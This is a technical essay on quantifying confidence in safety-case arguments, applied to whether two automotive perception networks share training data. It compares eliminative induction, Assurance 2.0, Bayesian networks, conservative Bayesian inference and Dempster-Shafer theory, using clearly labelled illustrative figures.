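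In the paper's worked example, an insulin pump, one deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. The developers accept this deficit partly because nobody has reported such faults in the word processor. An assessor should be wary of the same reasoning about training data, where a lack of complaints is weak evidence because few customers would notice that a vendor had sold the same footage twice.

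### Listing the reasons for doubt

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), start from the doubts. On their view, a favourable result means nothing by itself, and it raises confidence only by removing a specific reason to disbelieve the claim. They call these reasons defeaters and distinguish three kinds, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

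- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim: Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: Tweety is really a bat.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence standing but breaks the step to the conclusion: Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to do so.

The table applies this to the log and the search.

| Evidence | Kind | Defeater | What could remove it |
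|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Rebutting | An invoice shows that channel A's team bought footage from the vendor | A check of the purchasing accounts |
| Log | Undermining | Someone wrote the entries years later and backdated them | Outside timestamps, database creation times |
| Log | Undermining | The log leaves out files that the network was trained on | Comparison with the training computer's own records |
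| Log | Undermining | A "sole customer" entry repeats a supplier's unchecked declaration | The original contracts |
| Log | Undercutting | One fleet operator supplied both channels under different names | Company registers, direct enquiries |
| Log | Undercutting | The log covers channel A's images but not the data behind its starting weights | Records for the earlier network |
| Search | Rebutting | Further checks confirm more than 4,000 shared frames | A second search with a different method |
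| Search | Undermining | The engineer searched an incomplete copy of channel A's files | Comparison with the training computer's own records |
| Search | Undermining | The engineer tightened the threshold after seeing matches | A dated search plan |
| Search | Undermining | Reviewers wrongly rejected genuine matches | A blind review by a second team |
| Search | Undercutting | The method misses cropped or recompressed frames | Recall measured with planted frames |
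| Search | Undercutting | The frames checked came from too few drives | A sample spread over more drives |

An item in the last column removes a defeater only if the item has no serious defeater of its own. The developer keeps going until no credible doubt is left or further work would not be worthwhile.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters removed out of the number that count. Their example diagram, about the markings on a medical keypad, contains eight defeaters. Two are general doubts that more specific ones replace, so six count. The evidence removes four of these, giving a confidence of 4|6, read "four out of six". The two left open are that the test users, or the conditions they worked in, may have been atypical.

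The count is not a probability, and its proponents care more about the open doubts than about the total. If the developer removed nine of the twelve defeaters above, the result would be 9|12 whether the remaining three were trivial or severe. A developer could also improve the ratio by splitting one easily removed doubt into five. The list also contains one doubt twice, because an incomplete record of channel A's files would undermine both the log and the search.

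BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system used in cars, reports using both approaches. It prepared six safety cases with Bayesian networks between 2010 and 2016, and auditors issued certificates for them, including at ASIL D from 2013. For its 2018 certification it used eliminative induction, which it considers more honest because reviewers can doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. This is a company's account of its own product, and the auditors' acceptance of the numerical cases does not show that the numbers were right.

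For machine-learned components, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide argument templates with lists of typical defeaters, which a developer could use to check a list like the one above for omissions. They also suggest building a counter-case, in which someone tries to show that the claim is false. They describe deriving a level of confidence from the remaining defeaters as a research topic, and expect most developers to judge qualitatively whether the doubts still matter.

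### Evidence that tells a claim from its negation

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a stricter approach to safety cases, aimed partly at confirmation bias. Evidence that fits a claim is not enough. It must also be less probable if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, express this with a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good:

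log ( *P*(*E* | *C*) ÷ *P*(*E* | not *C*) )

Here *E* is the evidence and *C* is the claim that there is no material overlap. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio used so far, and higher values favour independence.

For the overlap search in the first invented example, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm to base 10 is about 0.48. If the search came back clean 85 per cent of the time when there was material sharing, instead of 30 per cent, the ratio would be 1.06 and the logarithm about 0.02. The safety case therefore needs to report the ratio or its logarithm as well as the search result.

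The developer also has to separate what the engineer measured from what the developer wants to conclude. "Reviewers confirmed no match at a distance of 10 bits" is the measured claim, and "there is no material overlap" is the useful one. A sideclaim states the conditions for moving from one to the other, such as that the engineer searched all the files used to train channel A. Confidence in the useful claim is then

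*P*(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the sideclaim

The clean search in the first example raised confidence in the useful claim from 80 to about 92 per cent. Multiplying this by the 90 per cent confidence in the sideclaim gives 83 per cent.

This figure is deliberately low because the product leaves out the chance that the channels share no data even though the sideclaim is false. If the engineer searched the wrong files, the assessor has learned nothing and should return to the original 80 per cent. Including that possibility gives 0.9 × 0.923 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 91 per cent. An assessor can use 83 per cent as a cautious lower bound but should not read the other 17 per cent as the probability that the channels share data.

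In Assurance 2.0, reviewers consider these numbers only after checking that every step of the argument is logically sound and searching for defeaters. The developer must remove each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Small doubts of the same kind can add up, so the developer has to count them. Ten unreadable vendor frames would hardly matter, but 10,000 alone would exceed the limit of 4,000 if channel A had been trained on them.

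### Two legs that stand on the same file list

Engineers call an argument with two separate lines of support two-legged, and the log and the search look like two good legs. Writing *d* for doubt, or one minus confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby combine two independent legs as

combined doubt = *d*₁ × *d*₂

If the log gives 90 per cent confidence, the search gives 80 per cent, and the two are independent, the combined doubt is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. But if the search removes only doubts the log had already removed, the doubt stays at 10 per cent. Their example has two legs with 49 per cent confidence each. The combined confidence is 74 per cent if the legs are independent, and anywhere from 49 to 98 per cent if their overlap is unknown.

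The log and the search are not independent if both rely on one list of channel A's files. Suppose channel A's team bought footage from a company that also supplied the vendor. If the team trained the network on that footage, deleted it and left it off the list, the log would show no purchase and the search would find no match, both because of the same omission. A shared team can have the same effect. An engineer who believes that a folder holds only test footage may leave it out of the log and, two years later, out of the search. Shared metadata can also cause both to fail. A camera clock that ran a day slow would corrupt the drive log and any search that matches frames by time. Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to look for such common deficits across the whole confidence argument, because reviewing each link in isolation can miss them.

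A Bayesian network makes the dependence explicit. It is a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain fact and arrows run from causes to effects. For each node, someone supplies its probabilities given the nodes that point to it, and the probability of any complete combination of facts is the product

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∏ *P*(*x*ᵢ | parents of *x*ᵢ)

For the claim about the vendor's frames, one node is material sharing and another is whether the file list is complete. Arrows run from both to the log and to the search. Suppose the list has a 10 per cent chance of omitting the batches that matter, and sharing has its usual prior of 20 per cent. The other invented probabilities are:

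| Situation | Log shows no purchase | Search is clean |
|---|---|---|
| List complete, data shared | 10% | 30% |
| List complete, data not shared | 100% | 90% |
| List incomplete, shared or not | 100% | 90% |

The probability that both items are favourable is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.117 if the channels share data and 0.9 if they do not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.13. The next table compares this with other cases.

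| What the assessor has | Probability of material sharing |
|---|---|
| Neither item | 20% |
| Log alone | 4.5% |
| Log and search, wrongly treated as independent | 1.9% |
| Log and search, with the shared list modelled | 3.1% |
| The same, but with a search that never misses a surviving file | 2.4% |
| The original log and search, with the list confirmed as complete | 0.8% |

Even a perfect search cannot reduce the doubt below 2.4 per cent, because it cannot find files that were not included in it. An independent reviewer could reduce the doubt far more by confirming the list against file hashes from the training computer's own records, which channel A's data team did not write.

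Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar result for software testing. In their invented example, the expected test answers come from the same specification as the software, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong. Incorrect software passes the tests 33 per cent of the time. If the developers first require evidence that the specification is testable, the figure falls to 13 per cent.

In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright used a Bayesian network to analyse two-legged arguments that combine testing with verification. In one plausible case, the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. They also found that, counterintuitively, a completely favourable second leg can reduce confidence in the whole argument.

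The overlap search shows how this can happen. Two large fleets in one city should produce a few harmless matches, such as repeated views of a landmark. Suppose a search of the complete files would find no candidates 2 per cent of the time without material sharing and never with it. Suppose also that a search of incomplete files would find none 60 per cent of the time. Finding no candidates then suggests that the list is incomplete, which discredits the log too. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of material sharing rises from 4.5 per cent with the log alone to about 16 per cent with both.

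Software cannot draw such a network from the safety argument, because the argument does not show which items of evidence depend on each other. Someone has to notice that the log and the search use the same list.

### Working from the worst case

A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible amount of overlap, from one frame to all 200,000. Few assessors could defend such a distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a limited belief, and the calculation uses the prior least favourable to the claim among those consistent with that belief. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2013 paper by Strigini and Povyakalo for a method that combines expert confidence with a record of failure-free operation to give a worst-case estimate of reliability.

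The same reasoning works for overlap. Let *θ* be the assessor's probability that the channels share nothing at all, and let *L* be the limit, here taken as a fraction of the vendor's drives. The remaining probability, 1 − *θ*, could lie anywhere. The amount of material sharing that a search is most likely to miss is the smallest, so the worst prior places everything else just above *L*. If a search with recall *r* finds nothing in *n* independent drives, confidence that sharing does not exceed the limit is at least

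*θ* ÷ (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *rL*)ⁿ)

With *θ* at 80 per cent, *L* at 2 per cent and *r* at 40 per cent, a clean sample from 60 drives raises the confidence only to 87 per cent, while one from 750 drives raises it to 99.9 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting belief. If the assessor is 80 per cent sure that sharing is at most 1 per cent, rather than zero, the 60 drives give 84 per cent confidence in the claim. If the assessor starts with no belief in the claim, the formula gives zero however many drives the engineer checks. A developer therefore still has to justify *θ*, probably from records.

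A similar rule can deal with frames that a search cannot examine. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) consider a stop-sign detector designed for German roads. Nobody can test it representatively everywhere else, so they assume that it always fails outside its intended area. If the permitted failure rate is 0.002 and 0.0005 of the car's use is outside the area, the tests must show a failure rate of at most about 0.0015 inside it.

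For the vendor's data, the developer would count every frame that a search cannot check as shared:

worst-case overlap = *u* + (1 − *u*) × bound for the frames checked

where *u* is the unchecked fraction. If 1,000 frames are too damaged to compare, *u* is 0.5 per cent and the developer can still meet the 2 per cent limit by showing that no more than about 1.5 per cent of the others are shared. If 70 per cent of the frames lack positions, as in the earlier example, they exceed the limit for repeated routes by themselves.

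### Keeping ignorance apart from disbelief

An assessor who gives a claim a probability of 50 per cent may have strong evidence on both sides or none on either. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting the assessor leave some belief uncommitted. The belief in a claim is the share of evidence that supports it. The claim's plausibility is one minus the belief in its negation, and the gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance.

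To combine two independent sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their shares and discards the contradictory combinations:

*m*(*X*) = ∑ *m*₁(*Y*) *m*₂(*Z*) ÷ (1 − *K*)

The sum covers every pair *Y* and *Z* that together leave exactly *X* possible, and *K* is the total for pairs in which *Y* and *Z* contradict each other. In an invented example, the log provides no support for material overlap but leaves half the belief uncommitted, because nobody has checked the suppliers' other customers.

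| Source | No material overlap | Material overlap | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Search | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Combined | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The belief in the claim is 79 per cent and its plausibility is 97 per cent. The difference of 0.18 is ignorance, which makes up most of the remaining doubt, so more evidence could help. If the 0.18 had been in the "material overlap" column, the developer would have had to deal with a known problem.

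The calculation has the same weakness as the product of doubts, because Dempster's rule in this form assumes independent sources. If the log and the search both depend on an incomplete list, combining them should not reduce the uncommitted share from 0.35 to 0.18.

The rule also gives strange results when sources disagree, as the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one expert assigns 0.99 to "no overlap" and 0.01 to "a few frames", while another assigns 0.99 to "thousands of frames" and 0.01 to "a few frames". The rule gives "a few frames" a belief of 1 because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible, even though both thought it very unlikely.

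Researchers have proposed many alternative combination rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled. They do not use the theory in Assurance 2.0, where reviewers deal with disbelief through defeaters before any calculation. A developer can still use the three columns to report a single item of evidence, because this requires no combination rule.

### The case against calculated confidence

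Patrick Graydon, a co-author of the paper on assured safety arguments, later became a leading critic of putting numbers on confidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examined twelve published techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to the inventors' own examples and looked for absurd results, which they found for nine techniques. The other three lacked an example that they could reproduce or adapt.

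One technique based on Dempster–Shafer theory calculates how well the evidence supports the claim that a developer has dealt with all hazards:

| Version of the argument | Support for the main claim |
|---|---|
| 21 hazards, favourable evidence for each | 0.801 |
| The same, but with strongly unfavourable evidence for one hazard | 0.765 |
| The same system and evidence, with 19 of the hazards described as one | 0.079 |

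Favourable evidence about the other hazards almost completely hides the unfavourable evidence about one. Merging hazards on paper, without changing the vehicle, then reverses the conclusion.

Averaging would have the same effect on the seven independence claims. If the developer has 99 per cent confidence in six of them and 5 per cent in the claim about pretrained weights, the average is 86 per cent. Splitting the claim about identical files into ten, one for each camera, raises the average to 93 per cent. But all the claims must hold, because a single shared cause can defeat independence, and confidence that they all hold cannot exceed 5 per cent.

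Another technique used a Bayesian network to calculate 89.5 per cent confidence in a system's safety, given 85 per cent confidence that a list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway raised the confidence in the list to 99.9 per cent, the result rose only to 90.0 per cent, and when they lowered it to 0.1 per cent, the result fell only to 86.4 per cent. An engineer who had almost no confidence that the list was complete would hardly have that much confidence in the system's safety.

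A third technique scores documents with a questionnaire. Graydon and Holloway imagined a hazard log written by one hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by another. The two work independently, their attendance at training is on file, and there is plenty of information about their competence, although it all shows that they are incompetent. Every question gets the best possible answer, so the log scores very highly. Using a questionnaire to check whether a vendor "has documented its record-keeping" would have the same flaw when assessing provenance.

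More generally, Graydon and Holloway complain that we lack evidence that any of these techniques works. One team tested its method on 31 students, but repeated judgements by the same student typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a five-step scale. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, but their opinions don't measure accuracy. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get the same answer from the same argument, whether different sound arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with lower scores have more accidents. They warn that until this is tested, people may trust a precise figure more than they should.

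Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the absurd results come from calculating with arguments that reviewers should already have rejected. In Assurance 2.0, nobody would accept a claim as true if it deserved only 5 per cent confidence, so nobody would do the calculation. For the hazard-list example, they multiply confidence in the other claims by confidence in the list. If confidence in the other claims is 90 per cent, the result is 76.5 per cent for the original list and 89.9 per cent for the nearly certain one. For the discredited list it would be 0.09 per cent. (Their report misquotes the critics' lowest input as 0.01 per cent, which does not affect the point.) They also argue that each part of a divided test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole, so splitting the campaign should not change the average much.

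The reply deals well with extreme cases. It is less convincing for a claim that deserves 70 per cent confidence, which one reviewer might accept as true and another reject. The result then depends mostly on the decision to accept, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer no experiment showing that reviewers make it consistently. Their formula can also mislead. In one of their examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence and a second method gives 90 per cent, which combine to 99.5 per cent. They multiply this by 90 per cent confidence that the two are independent and adequate, and get 89.5 per cent, which is less than testing alone gave. If the independence fails, testing presumably still gives 95 per cent confidence, which would make the total about 99 per cent.

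### What work on frontier AI changed

The strongest recent challenge to these methods came from safety cases for large AI models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied the formulas then available in Assurance 2.0 to an argument about AI-assisted cyberattacks. To reach 95 per cent confidence in a fragment with seven elements, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each element. They concluded that confidence in a complete case could easily fall to zero.

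One part of their argument had three steps: detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case, and take the system offline. Their confidence in the steps was 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Multiplying these gives 22 per cent. Adding the doubts instead gives zero confidence, because this more cautious method allows for any dependence between the steps.

Partly in response, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either formula for general use. The assessor now chooses a formula according to how the claims relate. They multiply the doubts for independent legs, take a weighted average for claims that each cover a separate part of the problem, and multiply the confidences for steps that all have to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby kept the 22 per cent for the three steps, where each depends on the one before, and argued that it is exact.

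The seven independence claims all have to hold too. If the doubts about them are independent, 95 per cent confidence in the whole set requires about 99.3 per cent in each, the same figure as in the AI case. The developer is unlikely to reach that for the labelling vendor, where reconstruction shows almost nothing. Averaging confidence across the claims would hide this problem without fixing it in the vehicle.

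### Choosing what to record

The frameworks give an assessor different kinds of help, and each depends on judgements that it cannot supply.

| Framework | What an assessor can learn from it | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Assured safety argument | Which step each gap in knowledge weakens | Whether a gap is tolerable |
| Eliminative argumentation | Which specific doubts are still open | Whether the list is complete, and how much each doubt matters |
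| Assurance 2.0 | Whether a result would look different if the claim were false | Both conditional probabilities, and when a claim counts as true |
| Bayesian network | How far a common weakness limits the combined evidence | Which arrows to draw, and the probabilities |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The lowest confidence that fits a stated belief | The belief itself |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | How much of the doubt is ignorance | The size of each share, and the rule for combining them |

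For the vendor's frames, the list of defeaters is the best place to start because it needs no invented numbers and the developer can use it to decide what to do next. The developer can then attach each open defeater to the step it weakens. Calculation is most useful where someone has measured the inputs, such as recall and the number of drives. Where no one has measured them, an assessor can vary the inputs to see which ones change the decision, as with the incomplete file list.

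In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists confirmation bias and after-the-fact assurance among the main weaknesses of current practice, and argues that a better process will help more than new notation. Reconstructed provenance always comes after the fact, but the developer can at least list the defeaters before the engineer runs the search.

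## Setting the discount and deciding what follows

Once the developer has answered as many defeaters as it can, the assessor has to decide whether the two channels may keep their lower ASILs. That decision depends on the discount, which is how much the assessor reduces the support given to a piece of evidence because of its known weaknesses. No standard prescribes how to set it. The procedure below is a proposal that combines the recall tests, audit practice and confidence frameworks already described with some rules from the nuclear industry.

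*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), published by Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), advises inspectors on a similar problem. Protective software is usually too complex for ordinary reliability calculations, so inspectors look at how well the supplier made it and at what an independent team found when it examined the finished product. For training data, collection records roughly correspond to the first kind of evidence and overlap searches to the second.

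### A procedure for the assessor

1. Fix the claim and the threshold. Before anyone runs a check, the developer and assessor agree in writing how much sharing is material and what will happen if the evidence cannot rule it out.
2. List the causes that the evidence cannot see. For a visual search, these include a common labelling team and common starting weights.
3. Obtain the measured recall of the check, using the files from the final training run. ONR similarly expects a team to show that a checking technique is adequate before using it, and to apply it to the finished product.
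4. Estimate how often a clean result would appear despite sharing, and how often it would appear without sharing. Do the same for the records.
5. Check whether the sources depend on each other, for example through one list of files.
6. Vary the assumptions to find the ones that would change the decision.
7. Decide. Nešić (2021) describes the usual idea behind calculated confidence, which is to compare it with a threshold set beforehand. An assessor who is not convinced asks for more information.

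### What the evidence leaves in the running case

In the running case, the assessor wants to know whether the vendor's 200,000 frames materially overlap channel A's training images. The evidence is channel A's collection log and a search for matching frames. The inputs below are illustrative, and a real assessment would need to support each with a measurement or a defended judgement.

| Input | Illustrative value |
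|---|---|
| Probability of material sharing before any evidence | 30% |
| Recall of the stronger check | 90% |
| Recall of the weaker check | 40% |
| False alarms from either check | 5% |
| Records show no sharing when there is some | 5% |
| Records show no sharing when there is none | 98% |

The calculation treats recall as the probability that the check detects material sharing, as if the search found either all the shared frames or none. This assumption is cautious, because a search that missed each frame independently would almost certainly find some of 4,000 shared frames. The calculation still requires planted test frames that resemble what the vendor really did.

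For a clean result from the stronger check, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.105

A prior of 30 per cent means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 0.105 gives odds of about 0.045, or a probability of about 4 per cent. The other rows use the same calculation.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of material sharing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30% |
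| Weaker check, clean | 0.63 | 21% |
| Stronger check, clean | 0.105 | 4% |
| Records show no sharing | 0.051 | 2% |
| Records and stronger check, if their errors are independent | 0.0054 | 0.2% |

Both checks would produce the same sentence in a safety case, "the search found no material overlap". The difference between 4 and 21 per cent comes entirely from recall and is the discount for the weaker check. The assessor should not subtract a further percentage for the evidence being late, since that would count the same weakness twice.

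Lateness can still matter if it gave the engineer a chance to adjust the search. The conditional probabilities should reflect this. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineer chose settings that would have given a clean result whatever the data contained. The stronger check would then come back clean 19 per cent of the time despite sharing, and the remaining probability would rise from 4 to about 8 per cent. A dated search plan removes most of this doubt and takes little effort.

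The records do better than the stronger search only because they are assumed to miss sharing 5 per cent of the time. If they missed it about 10 per cent of the time, the two would be equally good. At 20 per cent, the records would leave about an 8 per cent chance of sharing, and the search would be clearly better. An assessor therefore has no general reason to rank records above a search without testing the records.

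One such test checks the log against the purchasing accounts. The assessor randomly selects invoices for footage that channel A's team bought and looks for each purchase in the log. If the log contains all of 59 purchases selected this way, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it omits fewer than 5 per cent of the team's invoiced footage purchases. The test cannot reveal sharing that channel A's team did not know about.

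The result also depends on the starting probability, or prior. With the stronger check alone, a prior of 10 per cent falls to about 1 per cent, and a prior of 50 per cent falls to about 10 per cent. Someone has to choose the prior, perhaps from the number of companies that sell street footage in the region and how often earlier audits found resold recordings. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to keep an important role in such cases, because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). If two reasonable experts would choose 10 and 50 per cent, the assessor should report both results.

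### Causes that the search cannot see

The figure of 4 per cent covers shared images only. Suppose instead that the 30 per cent prior includes an 18 per cent chance of shared images and a 12 per cent chance that the channels share only an annotation team. A visual search cannot detect the team, so it returns a clean result as often as it would with no sharing. After a clean result from the stronger check, the probability of some material sharing is about 17 per cent, of which about 14 points come from the annotators. Even perfect recall would leave about 15 per cent. (ONR tells its inspectors to reject any claim that a complex system detects 100 per cent of its faults, and an assessor could treat a claim of perfect recall the same way.)

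Kläs and colleagues handle partial coverage this way for their stop-sign detector. They assume that half the detector's use outside its intended conditions happens abroad, and that satellite positioning identifies 99 per cent of those cases. They credit the positioning check with catching 49.5 per cent of all such use, because it cannot detect the other half, such as when the detector meets a redesigned sign at home.

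The developer would therefore gain more from finding out who labelled the vendor's frames than from improving the search. *Assurance 2.0* calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and recommends roughly equal, high confidence in every claim. It also suggests that 15 to 25 claims, each held with high confidence, might together deserve only medium confidence. A safety case can therefore support its main claim only moderately even when each individual claim is strong.

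### When both sources could be wrong together

Combining the records with the stronger check leaves 0.2 per cent only if their errors are independent, meaning that the check still has a 90 per cent chance of finding sharing that the records missed. If both rely on the same incomplete list of channel A's files, that chance is much lower.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "what if" exercises when nobody knows how closely two sources are related. The assessor can vary how often the search would also come back clean in cases where the records had missed sharing:

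| Search is also clean when the records have missed sharing | Probability of material sharing |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time (independent errors) | 0.2% |
| 50% of the time | About 1% |
| Always | About 2% |

In the last row, the search adds nothing to the records. Bloomfield and Rushby's conservative bound has the same effect, since it gives two sources no more confidence than the better one provides alone. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) accumulates independent evidence but averages dependent evidence. An average of the records and the search would lie between 2 and 4 per cent, so adding the clean search would leave the assessor slightly less confident than the records alone would. The conservative bound seems the better choice here, unless the clean result casts doubt on the file list.

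Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examine whether diverse arguments can raise confidence in a claim, much as diverse components can make a system more reliable. The benefit can be much smaller than multiplying the doubts would suggest. In one example from Littlewood and Wright (2007), *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, each leg alone leaves 12 per cent doubt and both together leave 4.5 per cent, whereas multiplying the doubts would give 1.4 per cent. In another, verification alone leaves 12 per cent, testing alone leaves 7.4 per cent, and the two together leave 6.2 per cent. These figures are calculated from chosen inputs, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

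ONR has a rule against counting one piece of work twice. If inspectors find a weakness in how a supplier made the software, the operator must carry out compensating activities that address it. The operator can use the same technique again for the independent examination only if the second use is suitably different, for instance with another analysis tool. For the vendor's frames, a search that makes up for the missing logs should not also serve as the independent check on the developer's conclusion. A second team could do that check with another kind of fingerprint and its own copy of the file list.

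### From shared data to joint failures

To see how much these differences matter on the road, suppose that both channels miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.0001 if they materially share data and 0.000001 if they do not. These values correspond to channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, with a correlation between their failures of 0.1 in the first case and zero in the second. If *q* is the remaining probability of sharing, the average joint failure rate is

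*q* × 0.0001 + (1 − *q*) × 0.000001

| Evidence | Average joint failure rate, as a multiple of the independent rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| Weaker check, clean | 22 |
| Stronger check, clean | 5 |
| Records show no sharing | 3 |
| Records and stronger check, if their errors are independent | 1.2 |

Assuming zero correlation without data sharing is optimistic, because some pedestrians are hard for almost any detector to see. If the correlation were 0.01 even with separate data, the multiples would be about 13 for the records, 15 for the stronger check and 30 for the weaker one. The order stays the same, but better evidence about data makes less difference. With an allowance of one joint miss in 100,000 encounters, a multiple of 10, the records and the stronger check pass if the correlation without sharing is assumed to be zero, but fail if it is assumed to be 0.01.

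The average also does not show how the risk is distributed. Every car of the model carries the same two networks, so either all the cars have the problem or none do. After a clean result from the stronger check, there is a 96 per cent chance that joint failures are as rare as the developer hopes and a 4 per cent chance that they are 100 times more common in every car. A manufacturer might accept the average risk but not a 4 per cent chance that the whole fleet has the problem.

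The figures are useful for ranking evidence and deciding where to spend money, but they do not show compliance with ISO 26262, whose analysis of dependent failures is qualitative. A common cause with a probability of 4 per cent may still be plausible, and the developer must then deal with it.

### How much credit reconstruction should earn

Assessors could reasonably adopt different policies on reconstructed provenance. The strictest gives it no credit towards ASIL decomposition, although a confirmed match can still defeat the independence claim. One argument for this policy is that decomposition is optional, and a developer who wants the lower ASILs can keep proper records from the start. A firm rule also gives future projects a reason to keep those records and avoids arguments about matching thresholds.

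ONR is similarly firm about diverse computer systems. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based protection systems fail independently. For a single such system, it accepts a claim of at best one failure in 10,000 demands. Where a plant needs higher reliability than that to prevent a large radioactive release, ONR expects the second system to be simple hardware. At the Sizewell B power station in England, the two protection systems together had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

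The strict policy requires the assessor to ignore good information. The probability of sharing stays at 30 per cent however thorough the search is, and the developer may have to discard 200,000 harmless frames, some of which show rare and useful scenes. The policy also discourages searching, because the developer gains nothing from a clean result and could lose the decomposition if the search finds a match.

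A more moderate policy gives reconstruction credit up to its measured recall. The developer gets more credit for a better search, and the assessor can explain the size of the discount. Kläs and colleagues follow the same principle. They recommend using advanced methods to detect unfamiliar inputs but doubt that these methods should count in a numerical argument, because nobody has a representative set of such inputs to measure them on.

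They also show how a known weakness can make a target stricter. Their stop-sign detector may fail on at most 0.2 per cent of signs, so it must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test on 100,000 images. If 0.1 per cent of the test labels could be wrong, they assume that each wrong label hides a failure, so the detector must miss fewer than 64.

This policy is only as reliable as the recall test, and a developer who plants copies that are easy to find will earn too much credit. The result also looks more precise than it is, especially when the prior is little more than a guess.

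The most permissive policy lets a strong reconstruction override poor records. It is easiest to defend for facts that anyone can check in the files. If the log is disorganized but a thorough search of the complete training sets finds no common frames, there is little reason to trust the log over the search. A note in ISO/PAS 8926 describes a comparable trade-off for reused software, where the classification balances the faults that development may have left behind against the ability of later activities to find them.

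Careless developers would then get the same result as careful ones for less work. A search also cannot supply facts that were never in the files, such as the annotators' instructions. ONR accepts less evidence on one side when the evidence on the other is stronger, but it requires both sides to be sound.

The moderate policy suits shared files, neighbouring frames and repeated routes, where a developer can measure recall. The strict policy is more appropriate for labelling teams and guidelines, where nobody can measure it. ONR's definition of software diversity supports being strict about people, because it covers all the staff involved in a system's life cycle. ONR says that inspectors should lower a claim of very high reliability if the two systems are similar in any respect, but it does not say by how much. Reconstruction should override the records whenever it produces a confirmed match,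 because a log entry cannot change the fact that two recordings are identical.

### When the records and the check disagree

Suppose channel A's records show no purchase from the vendor, but the stronger check gives an estimate of shared frames between the two datasets that is above the agreed limit of 4,000. The likelihood ratio for the check is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Multiplying this by the records' likelihood ratio of 0.051 gives about 0.92, so the two findings almost cancel out and the probability of material sharing is 28 per cent, close to its starting value.

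The assessor should then have reviewers examine the matches. They can check each pair for the same pedestrians in the same positions or the same speck of dirt on the lens, and compare the recording times. If reviewers would wrongly confirm an overlap in only one in 1,000 cases without material sharing, their confirmation raises the probability of material sharing to about 95 per cent, even with the favourable records. If they find that the matches are different streets that look alike, the assessor can treat the check as clean, using the combined recall of the search and the reviewers.

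A confirmed overlap does not show that anyone lied, since channel A's supplier and the vendor may have bought the same drives from a third company. The assessor should trace a few of the matching drives back through the contracts to find out whether this happened.

If the log did omit a purchase, correcting that entry would not be enough. When independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, ONR expects the operator to re-examine the whole production process for similar errors and then repeat enough of the checks. For the two channels, the assessor would have to withdraw the assumption that the records miss only 5 per cent of sharing. The developer would need to test the log again, and any claim about channel B's 600,000 documented frames that relies on channel A's log would again be in doubt.

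The opposite conflict can also occur, when an invoice shows a purchase from the vendor but a search finds nothing. With the same inputs, the probability of sharing is about 68 per cent. People rarely record a purchase that never happened, but the team may have bought the footage and never used it. A complete training manifest could show whether they did use it.

### Choosing a remedy

An assessor can accept the case when each separate claim about shared data stays within its limit under both the cautious and the favourable assumptions. The developer must also have dealt with the other plausible common causes of failure, since two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen can fail together even when the evidence about their data is good.

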